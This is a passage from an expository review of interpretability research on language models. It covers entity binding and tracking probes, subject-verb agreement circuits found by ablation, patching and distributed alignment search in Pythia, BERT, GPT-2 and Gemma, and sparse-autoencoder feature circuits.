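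The method is biased, though, because averaging over lists with different names removes anything tied to a particular name. The average change therefore could not reveal lookup by content, even if the model also used it. The share of variation explained is a better guide to how much order leaves out. Order leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained in Qwen2.5 1.5B and half in Llama 3.2 3B.

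Steering also failed more often when Zhou stated the facts in short paragraphs with varied verbs instead of tidy lists. Success fell from 80.5 to 44.5 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 29.3 to 14.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering works only in a narrow band of layers, roughly two thirds to four fifths of the way up in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Beyond that band, the vector increasingly reflects the answer itself.

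Models may not start out this way. In an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B, after 5 billion training tokens, reversing the facts barely affected the change (a cosine of 0.98), as if the vector encoded the name in the question. By 42 billion tokens the cosine had fallen to −0.61, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

### The middle of a long list

Order is a less reliable guide when there are many facts. Zhou found that in lists of eight, the addresses of later facts lie closer together. Steering success for Qwen2.5 7B was 33.7 per cent on these lists, compared with 75.6 per cent on lists of four built from the same words. The first fact remained the easiest to reach.

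Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same weakness with their patching test on lists of 20 facts. In Gemma 2 2B, the information needed to find the answer builds up at the last position in layers 16 to 18 of 26. For facts at either end of the list, the order information in the moved vector almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many others came from neighbouring facts, so the model apparently encodes the order of middle facts only approximately.

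The model makes up for this with names and pointers, which pick out a single fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expressed the mixture as a score for each fact *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*₁ · N(*i*; *p*, σ) + *w*₂ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*₃ · [*i* = *r*]

N is a bell curve centred on the place *p*, and it is wider when *p* is near the middle of the list. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The fact containing the queried name is *l*, and the fact the pointer points to is *r*. The weights for names and pointers vary with the place in the list. The formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact index, without names or pointers, scored 0.44, which is worse than assigning every fact the same probability.

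Which backup the model uses depends on the word order within each fact. When the wanted word comes first, as "key" does in "The key is in box B", the model relies mostly on the pointer, and removing the name term from the formula makes little difference. When the wanted word comes last, the model relies more on the name. Tests with only two or three facts, like most in Feng and Steinhardt's paper, would not have shown this pattern.

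Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B are small. When they inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between facts in Gemma 2 2B, the name signal weakened and the order signal became more blurred, especially for the first half of the list.

### What Pythia and OLMo 2 retrieve

Ravulapalli and Chadha used smaller models and tested only whether a probe at the end of the prompt can identify the right item. Each prompt lists six entities, each paired with a one-word task, then adds distracting tokens and ends with "The task for [entity] is:". The pairs are redrawn for every prompt, so a probe can't succeed by memorising which task goes with which entity. Choosing at random among the six tasks would be right 17 per cent of the time.

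They trained the probe on a fixed middle layer of each Pythia model. At the end of training, accuracy was near this baseline for the 160M and 410M models, but between 65 and 71 per cent for models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Size made little difference within this larger group.

Fixing the layer in advance avoids choosing one that scores well by chance, but it puts a model that retrieves the answer at a later layer at a disadvantage. The figures for the larger models are not upper limits, since a second implementation, which chose a layer of Pythia-1.4B on separate data, reached 97.2 per cent. The choice of layer probably does not fully explain the low result for 410M, because its probe accuracy also stayed between 6 and 15 per cent in Ravulapalli and Chadha's steering experiments, where they selected the layer on validation data.

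The OLMo 2 data point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Probe accuracy rose to 2.33 times the baseline in OLMo 2 1B over 14 checkpoints, and to 1.58 times the baseline in the 13B model. The 7B series stops after 34 billion training tokens and shows no clear rise. Ravulapalli and Chadha have only summary figures for this family, without the code that produced the probes, so nobody can check how the layers were chosen.

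The probe identifies the correct task much more often than the model's answers do. In one set of 400 prompts, the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B answered 272 wrongly, and the probe identified the correct task in 225 of those. In 78 of the 225, the model gave the correct task at least a sixth of the probability it assigned to the six candidates, which is the share an even split would give, and in the other 147 it gave less.

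Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether information was lost on the way to the output by training one classifier on the final vector and another on the scores the model computes from it. Neither was reliably better on the last checkpoint's errors. But the comparison could hardly have shown a difference, because the classifiers had only 20 training examples per task and were tested on new wording. They were right on 14 and 18 per cent of the errors, about as good as guessing among the six options.

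Steering can change the model's answer. Whenever the model and the probe disagreed, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the vector away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This raised the accuracy of the final Pythia-1.4B checkpoint from 32.3 to 75.3 per cent. At step 8,000 the same procedure slightly lowered accuracy, but pushing towards the true answer fixed 239 of 298 errors. The later layers could already respond to a correct push at that stage, but the probe often chose the wrong answer. Neither result proves that the model normally uses the direction the probe found.

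These probes read the item after the model has had a chance to retrieve it, so they don't show whether the model found it by tag, order or name. The jump between 410M and 1B could come from better storage of the pairs or better retrieval.

### When the key moves

If the prompt continues with "Someone moves the key to box A," the original binding needs updating. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) distinguishes this updating from static binding and notes that earlier research on how updating works internally was confined to toy models.

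A probe can easily pick up what a text first declared instead of the current state. On a task about the contents of boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe recovered the declared contents with 54 to 87 per cent accuracy, but the current contents with at most 29 per cent. They also probed four code models for the final value of a variable. On real Python programs, the probe did no better than choosing among the values in the prompt. It did much better on programs where the model has to work out a value that never appears in the text. When the model got these programs wrong, the probe found the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline rate, though never more accurately than the model's own scores did.

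Boxes may also be an unfairly hard test for small models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) replaced them with natural stories, which offer many more cues than a list of arbitrary pairs, and found human-level tracking at 410 million parameters when the test did not require the model to state the answer explicitly. The study measured the model's output, not its activations, but its finding is a reason not to interpret the near-chance probe result for Pythia-410M as a general inability to bind.

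Jeon and Strube (2025), in *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*, looked for entity tracking in attention weights. They counted every noun phrase as an entity, averaged attention across all heads in the last layer of each of five small models, and measured how much of it linked entity tokens to each other or to the rest of the text. In film reviews, pairs with at least one entity token received over 70 per cent of the attention.

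Noun phrases are so common that evenly spread attention could give the same result. If half the tokens belong to noun phrases, about 75 per cent of all pairs contain at least one such token. Jeon and Strube then fine-tuned the models to classify the sentiment of the reviews, which raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 26 to 52 per cent. They write that attention between entities rose in all five models, but by their own figures it fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points in four and rose by 0.04 in the other. The experiment reveals little about binding, because classifying sentiment doesn't require a model to keep two entities apart.

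### Tables, code and trees

A table row binds each column to a value. Fadlon and Bar (2026), in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, examined which layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B help with such input. They wrote table rows as text and fine-tuned the models to predict, for example, whether a patient has heart disease. Before fine-tuning, they kept the pretrained weights in the first few layers and gave all later layers random weights. The token vectors always kept their pretrained values.

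For tables, keeping the first pretrained layer gave nearly all the benefit of pretraining, and models cut down to that layer alone did about as well as complete ones. On text tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, each further pretrained layer tended to help. Similarly, when the unmodified models were probed, accuracy was almost flat across layers for tables but rose for text. Pretraining helped with tables when there were few examples, most clearly between 128 and 512, but the advantage was much smaller from about 1,000 examples upward.

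The later layers may still encode a table's layout, because the probes predicted only the final label, such as heart disease, and not which value belongs to which column. Written-out rows also keep each value close to its column name, so one layer of attention may be enough to connect them. Answering "What is in the third column?" could well depend on later layers, but Fadlon and Bar tested only classification.

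Code has a nested structure, which might lead one to expect the vectors of a program's tokens to be arranged like a tree. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested this using the distances between token vectors. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of two distances. The measure is

δ = (largest sum − second largest sum) / 2

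In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is 0. In the tree for "The dog chased the cat", for example, the sums for "The", "dog", the second "the" and "cat" are 2, 6 and 6. The corners of a square with sides of 1 give sums of 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41. Yang and colleagues divide δ by the largest distance between any two points, which makes it 0.29 for the square.

In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, code prompts were the least tree-like of the four kinds tested, with a median score of 0.68 in the last layer (lower is more tree-like), and mathematics problems were the most tree-like, at 0.55. In the version trained specially on code, code prompts became the most tree-like, at 0.44. In the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, code scored about 0.66, the same as general-knowledge questions. Formal structure in a prompt is evidently not enough to produce a tree-like arrangement.

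These numbers can be used as rankings at most. The triangle inequality limits the measure as printed to at most 0.5, but Yang and colleagues report values up to 0.996 in the middle layers, so they must have calculated something slightly different.

The model could encode a tree even if a high value were correct, because the measure uses every direction of the activations, including those for word identity and position. A structural probe selects the directions that best fit a tree and ignores the rest, so it could recover the nesting of a program from vectors whose overall distances are far from tree-like.

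## Interventions that trace subject-verb agreement

An intervention changes an activation partway through a run and lets the remaining layers compute the output from the altered value. This can show whether later layers use the information a probe finds, which the probe can't show because it leaves the model unchanged. Subject–verb agreement is a convenient test case because changing one word of the input, "key" to "keys", changes the correct verb from singular to plural.

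### Erasing number from BERT

A probe can still help to decide what to change. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural in BERT's vectors. The probe's weights θ define a direction, which they removed from each vector *r*:

*r*′ = *r* − (θ · *r* / ‖θ‖²) θ

The researchers trained a new probe on the modified activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover grammatical number. They then had BERT choose the form of a masked verb in sentences from Wikipedia.

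Probes recovered grammatical number from the subject noun almost perfectly in every layer. Erasing number at the noun lowered BERT's accuracy on the verb only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the verb's position lowered accuracy only after layer 9. So number is still decodable at the noun in the top layers, but BERT no longer uses that copy to choose the verb.

Erasure might also hurt performance simply by damaging the vectors. To check, Lasri and colleagues erased directions learned from verbs at the noun, and directions learned from nouns at the verb. Neither hurt performance much, which also shows that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. They also blocked attention over ranges of layers. Stopping the verb's position from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while stopping every position from doing so lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information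 about number evidently reaches the verb through other words.

### Swaps, averages and two measures

Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from a run on another input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the input that receives the activations the base and the input that supplies them the source. If the base is "The key to the cabinet" and the source is "The keys to the cabinet", and patching moves the prediction towards "are", then the patched activations must differ in a way that depends on the subject's number.

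Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over many sentences. If half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the average favours neither, but it keeps whatever the component contributes to every sentence. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) describes two alternatives. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which removes that constant part too. Resample ablation inserts the activation from a randomly chosen prompt, which keeps the values realistic.

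Yao and colleagues measure the effect of such changes with the agreement gap:

G = average of log [p(verb that fits the base) / p(verb that fits the source)]

The fully trained Pythia-1b has a gap of 3.48 on base sentences, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. On source sentences the gap is −3.48. Two measures follow from it:

necessity = (G on base − G after mean ablation) / (G on base)

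sufficiency = (G on base − G after swap) / (G on base − G on source)

Necessity is 100 per cent if ablating a component leaves the model with no preference between the verbs. Sufficiency is 100 per cent if swapping the component has the same effect as swapping the subject. Both can be negative when a component works against agreement. Low necessity is ambiguous because a component may have a backup. If two heads carried the same signal and either was enough, ablating one would change nothing, even though the model normally uses both.

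### Narrowing down 131,072 neurons

Evaluating one component takes Yao and colleagues one to two seconds on a graphics card. Testing every neuron in Pythia-1b separately, at one position and on one measure, would take one and a half to three days. They therefore used relevance patching (RelP), which scores all the neurons at one position in about 40 seconds, to shortlist neurons for testing.

RelP improves on an older shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping an activation by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change. This estimate goes wrong when the response isn't a straight line. Pythia's neurons apply a function called GELU, which multiplies the input by a gate that rises from 0 to 1 as the input increases. Suppose a swap earlier in the model moves a neuron's input from −0.75 to 2.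 The neuron's output rises from −0.17 to 1.95, but the curve is almost flat at −0.75, so the gradient predicts almost no change. RelP holds the gate fixed at its current value, 0.23, and predicts a rise of 0.23 × 2.75, or about 0.6. That is still too low, but it keeps the neuron in the calculation. RelP also holds attention weights and the scaling of the residual stream fixed.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared both shortcuts, attribution patching and RelP, with true activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with true patching, and RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better in Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and Gemma 2 2B.

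Yao and colleagues use a version that needs only the base sentence:

score = average of (neuron's activation × gradient of the agreement gap)

Some researchers treat a high score as a reason to test a neuron, then use ablations and swaps to establish what it does. Others have traced agreement through features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of individual neurons.

### From the subject to the verb in Pythia-1b

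The main test sentences resemble "The guard near the doctors" and draw on 16 nouns for people and six prepositions. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to find components and another 192 to evaluate them. Their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Layers are numbered from 0 to 15 and the heads in each layer from 0 to 7.

Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. Yao and colleagues measured their activations on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words. All ten are far more active on plural nouns, so at this stage singular is marked only by the absence of a plural signal. Neuron 3793 in layer 5, for instance, averages 3.31 on plurals and about −0.10 on both singular nouns and other words.

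"Guard" and "guards" have different vectors from the start, so the ten neurons strengthen a distinction that already exists. Yao and colleagues suspect that layer 0's neurons turn the word's identity into a signal for number. They left that layer out of the circuit because ablating it at the subject made the right verb much less likely overall, while ablating layer 5 made almost no difference.

Head 7 in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb. It draws on the subject directly and on the preposition "near", but the link from the subject has about twice the effect. Some of the information therefore passes through "near" on its way to the verb, much as it passes through other words in BERT.

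The remaining eight neurons act at that last word, in layers 14 and 15. None could be in layer 13, because the heads and neurons of a Pythia layer work in parallel. Three of the eight promote the correct verb. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 is active after plural subjects, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have" and suppresses "is", "was" and "has". The other two are active after singular subjects, so singular also has its own positive signal at this stage.

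The last five neurons push towards the wrong verb, and ablating all five raises the gap by 24.7 per cent. It is unclear why training would produce them. Africa mentions hedging against uncertainty as the role of comparable attention heads in GPT-2, but Yao and colleagues do not test that explanation for these neurons.

The table shows how ablations and swaps change the gap from its normal value of 3.48.

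| Components changed | Gap after ablation | Necessity | Gap after swap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 neurons and the head | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| All neurons in the chosen layers, and the head | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
| The head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| One direction in the head | 1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
| The rest of the head | 3.64 | −5% | 3.71 | −3% |

The full circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78 per cent. After the ablation, the right verb is still about twice as likely as the wrong one. The circuit's sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83 per cent. After the swap, the wrong verb is about ten times as likely as the right one.

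The second row covers all 114,688 neurons in layers 1 to 12 at the subject and in layers 14 and 15 at the last word. Changing them all has only slightly more effect than changing the 18. In the opposite test, Yao and colleagues left the circuit alone and gave all the other neurons in those layers activations from different sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the other sentence's subject had the same number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number, so these other neurons had very little influence on the choice of verb.

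The head alone accounts for most of the circuit's effect, and adding the 18 neurons raises necessity by 11 points and sufficiency by 15. The combined swap can't show that the ten subject neurons feed the head, because it sets the head's output directly, whatever those neurons do. Yao and colleagues tested that connection separately by swapping a neuron's activation twice, once normally and once with the path through the head blocked. Any effect that disappears the second time must pass through the head. They traced the neurons that read from the head in a similar way. By the end of training, most of the top-ranked neurons in both groups work mainly with head 7 in layer 13.

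### One direction out of 256

The head outputs 256 values. Swapping them one at a time could miss the signal for grammatical number, because a model may spread one piece of information over many of them.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

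*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8. The base input has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and the source input has *p* = *q* = 1. Replacing the base's *h*₁ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". It should have become "true" if *h*₁ stored *p*. Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees before the swap separates *p* from *q*, and swapping the first coordinate then changes the answer to "true".

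Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. When the search is for a single direction *v* of length 1, the swap is

*x*′ = *x* + (*x*ₛ · *v* − *x* · *v*) *v*

where *x* is the base activation and *x*ₛ the source activation. The formula replaces the amount of *v* in the base and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. Training adjusts *v* by gradient descent until the altered run predicts the source's verb, without changing the language model.

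Yao and colleagues ran this search three times on the head's output, with nearly identical results. Changing the one direction has slightly more effect than changing the whole head. Changing the other 255 dimensions slightly increases the preference for the right verb, so a single number can represent the head's contribution to agreement.

DAS searches for a direction that produces the desired output, so it could in principle find one that does so by accident. When Geiger and colleagues tried it on untrained networks, it failed on small ones but partly succeeded when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. This is less of a worry for Pythia-1b, because the direction works on sentences outside the training set and the rest of the head has almost no effect.

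A successful swap also doesn't establish what a direction represents. In a fine-tuned BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". With a second search, they split it almost perfectly into representations of the two words' identities. Yao and colleagues' pairs differ only in the noun's number, so a swap within a pair can't work by replacing one noun with a different one.

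### The same behaviour from a changing circuit

Yao and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints to trace how the circuit formed in Pythia-1b and the ten versions of Pythia-410m. A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct verb for both the singular and the plural subject. At steps 256 and 512, the models prefer singular verbs regardless of the subject, so they get almost every pair wrong. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b gets 99.0 per cent of pairs right, and the median for the smaller models is 96.9 per cent.

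Agreement accuracy then stays fairly stable, ending at 94.8 per cent for Pythia-1b and a median of 91.7 per cent for Pythia-410m. Pythia-1b's final checkpoint makes errors only in sentences where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject.

The components behind this behaviour change much more. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject by their RelP scores and estimated how many top-ranked neurons are needed to reach 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. The table gives that number for Pythia-1b, along with the lower of the two measures, in per cent, for three heads.

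| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The number of neurons falls sharply until step 18,000 and then rises somewhat. The exact counts are uncertain because Yao and colleagues tested only sets whose sizes are powers of two and estimated the values in between. The neurons stay largely the same, but the head they work through changes. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them are still in the final set.

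Pythia runs the attention heads and neurons of each layer in parallel, so neurons can't process the output of heads in their own layer. Layer 15 is the last, so only the final matrix can process what its heads add. The output of a head in layer 13 can still pass through the neurons of layers 14 and 15, including the eight in the final circuit. The change of head might therefore give the model an advantage, but there was no consistent pattern in the smaller models. The leading head changed in six of the ten smaller models, moving to an earlier layer in three, to a later layer in two and to another head in the same layer in one.

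In eight of the ten small models, the number of subject neurons needed fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end of training. In the other two, training error jumped suddenly, and the number of neurons needed rose again at the same points. Agreement was unaffected in one of these two models, but its final set contained none of the 12 neurons that had been enough at step 50,000, so training had evidently replaced that part of the mechanism.

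An earlier comparison of Pythia models likewise found that components can change while the overall method stays the same. Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early circuit provides a scaffold for the smaller one, though they have not tested this.

### Relative clauses, Wikipedia and adverbs

A circuit found with one kind of sentence might work only for that kind. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the circuit on other constructions and on 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as "The walls of the nave". They wrote the singular or plural counterpart of each opening by hand.

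| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No words in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency was also 82 per cent with 13 new subject nouns and 85 per cent with 36 new verb pairs, such as "runs" and "run". Extra adjectives and opening phrases such as "In the park" made little difference.

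Sufficiency dropped to 42 per cent when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The gap after the swap was +0.56, so the model still preferred, on average, the verb that fitted the original subject. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last eight neurons may work only right after a noun phrase. But the circuit also works well after the object relative clauses, which end in a verb, "liked". The model more likely uses other neurons after an adverb, and Yao and colleagues could check this by searching for neurons at that position.

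The circuit also depends partly on the researchers' choices. They took high-ranking neurons from RelP, added a few they had found by other methods, and removed three of the resulting 21 because they contributed little. Another team might have chosen a slightly different set, but the choice was not arbitrary, since all 18 remaining neurons rank in RelP's top 35.

The circuit describes only one route for the information. Yao and colleagues left out head 2 in layer 15, which scores 14.2 per cent by itself, and neurons at the preposition, which carry some of the signal. They built this detailed circuit only for Pythia-1b, so it is unknown whether the smaller models' final circuits would be as compact.

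### Attention patterns and effects in GPT-2 small

Yao and colleagues chose the head in layer 13 for its effect on the verb, but researchers have often chosen heads by where they attend. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* shows that this can be misleading. Its experiment uses four heads in GPT-2 small that reliably attend from verbs to their subjects, and 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which can continue with "blooming" (describing the flower) or "made" (describing the bed).

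The test forces all four heads to attend only to "bed". It then measures the model's preference on a scale from 0, where it continues as if "bed" were the only noun, to 1, where it continues as if "flower" were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated "flower" as the subject. The four heads had a reliably larger effect than randomly chosen ones on the model's predictions across all possible next words, but not on its choice between the two test words. Information about the subject probably also reaches the output by other routes. The test concerns which noun the model describes, and agreement in number might depend on different heads.

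Africa selected attention heads in GPT-2 small by their effect on verb endings. For simple prompts such as "Alice", which should be followed by "walks", not "walk", a circuit of 12 of the model's 144 heads reached 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent for the full model. For the most complex prompts, the circuit needed 125 heads and reached 80 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the full model.

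These figures are weak evidence about agreement. The basic prompts all have singular subjects, so a circuit that always favoured "walks" would do well on them. On prompts with plural subjects, such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads reached only 53 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the full model. The complex prompts include negation, and after "did not" the right form is "walk" whatever the subject.

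Africa also left out all the MLP neurons and added heads one at a time, which can miss heads that matter only in combination. In Pythia-1b, neurons do much of the computation after the head has passed on the subject's number. A search restricted to heads could therefore need many of them to compensate for the missing neurons, so the jump from 12 to 125 doesn't prove that GPT-2 uses most of its heads for agreement.

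### A signal shared by English and Spanish

The closest match to Pythia-1b's circuit is in the first-generation Gemma 2B. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects, where a relative clause followed each subject. One head had by far the largest effect in both English and Spanish. It is also head 7 in layer 13, but this is a coincidence, since Gemma 2B has more layers than Pythia-1b and the numbering has no common meaning across models.

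In English, this head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, while a less influential head in layer 17 focuses on the subject noun. A search for heads that attend to subjects could easily have missed the more influential head. That head could still pick up the subject's number despite its broad attention, because the word "that" and the verb of the relative clause already carry some information about the number by the middle layers.

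Ferrando and Costa-jussà computed the principal components of the head's outputs, and the first one clearly separated singular from plural subjects. This component is the direction of greatest variation and was not trained to change the verb, so the result provides some independent support for the idea that a head can carry number in one dimension.

A single neuron in the same layer, number 2069, reads this signal. It can do so because Gemma runs a layer's neurons after its heads, which Pythia does not. Gemma's neurons can also take large negative values, unlike Pythia's, so neuron 2069 can handle both numbers, whereas Pythia-1b uses separate neurons for singular and plural. In both English and Spanish, neuron 2069 promotes plural verbs when it is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

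To test whether the two languages share the signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction *d* they had found with English sentences and used it to change the head's output on Spanish ones:

new output = old output ± α*d*

They chose the strength α on separate examples. Adding the direction made the model prefer plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. Most other likely next words stayed the same, so the change was fairly specific to grammatical number.

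The pattern recurred in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, each with its own leading head. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the Spanish preference for both singular and plural subjects but fully reversed it only for plural ones. All three models come from the same developer. Spanish and English both mark plural subjects on the tested verbs, "to be" and "to have".

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. For each language, they patched every head in turn and recorded the size of its effect, then correlated the resulting maps between languages within the same model. The maps were more similar between two languages with subject-verb agreement than between a language with it and a language without it.

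English is a useful check because most of its present-tense verbs change form only after "he", "she" or "it". The map for English became more similar to those of languages with richer verb endings in exactly these cases. The prompts had the same format in the English cases where the verb does not change, so the shared format alone is unlikely to explain the similarity.

Gidi and colleagues asked models for the verb form directly, with prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", and analysed only cases the models got right. The subject was always a pronoun right next to the verb. Their results show that models use some of the same heads across languages to match a verb to a known subject. The prompts don't test whether models also find the subject in the same way across languages when another noun stands between it and the verb.

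## Feature dictionaries and neurons as units of explanation

Ten of the neurons in Pythia-1b's agreement circuit are easy to describe because they all respond to plural nouns. Many neurons are harder to describe. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one neuron that affects agreement in Llama 3.1 8B is positive at the end of joined names such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural words in other languages, such as the German verb "werden". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A circuit made of them may predict a model's behaviour well but still be hard to understand.

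A common explanation is that models represent more properties than they have neurons. They could do this by giving each property its own direction, a pattern spread over many neurons, and letting the directions overlap slightly. Directions would then be better units of explanation than neurons, but researchers would have to find them without knowing in advance what each one represents.

### How a feature dictionary works

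A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers, *f*:

*f* = ReLU(W(*x* − *b*₀) + *b*₁)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the list:

*x̂* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b*₂

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and the matching *f* is its strength. The usual training loss, averaged over activations from a large body of text, is

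‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once. Without the second term, the SAE could copy any vector perfectly using two features per coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative, which would reveal nothing. The features need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the copy, by halving every *f* and doubling every *v*.

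The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. Suppose an activation consists of one feature of true strength *s*. The loss is then (*s* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *s* − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE records a strength of 1 as 0.9 and misses any feature weaker than 0.1. Newer designs change the encoder or the penalty, partly to avoid this. Some of the activation is always left over, and researchers call this remainder, *x* − *x̂*, the error term.

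A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE, but it predicts the combined output of a layer's MLP neurons from their input instead of copying the vector it receives. It therefore imitates the layer's computation, while an SAE only describes an activation before or after it. This lets a researcher follow a feature from the layer's input to its output without going through the polysemantic neurons in between.

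### Feature circuits in Pythia-70M

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to trace subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Separate SAEs were trained on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. Each of these activations is a vector of 512 numbers, and each dictionary has 64 times as many features, or 32,768. The SAEs did not capture 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept this error as extra nodes in the circuit, so that the features and errors add up exactly to the original activations.

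They then estimated how much each node affects the choice of verb when the subject changes from singular to plural. Patching every node separately would take too long, so they used integrated gradients. This method moves a node's value in ten steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in value. The average can therefore include steep changes in the node's effect that the gradient at the starting point misses. Nodes with a large enough effect go into the circuit, and a similar calculation selects the connections between them.

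To test a circuit, they applied mean ablation to everything outside it and measured the model's preference for the right verb, *m*:

faithfulness = (*m* with the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with the whole model − *m* with nothing)

"Nothing" means every node is at its average. The count includes only nodes from layer 2 onwards, because earlier ones mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words.

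Averaged over four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. People hired to rate the units also found features easier to interpret than neurons.

The comparison is less lopsided than it looks because some of the 100 nodes are error terms, each a whole vector of 512 numbers that nobody has interpreted. Leaving out the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, though leaving out those in the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes and neurons are not fairly comparable. They also use "neuron" to mean any one of the 512 numbers in an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream, not a unit inside the MLP.

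The paper's most detailed example is agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" and not "do". The paper describes two pathways in the circuit for this task. In one, features that respond to the number of the main subject directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, the model carries the subject's number to the end of the relative clause, using features that mark the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. The circuit overlaps considerably with the one for agreement across prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars"), so Pythia-70M seems to process the two structures in much the same way. It overlaps less with the circuit for agreement inside the relative clause.

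Marks and colleagues limited this diagram to 86 nodes to keep it readable. Its faithfulness is only 0.21, so the two pathways describe about a fifth of the behaviour. The rest may follow the same routes through weaker features or follow other routes.

### Choosing the right neurons

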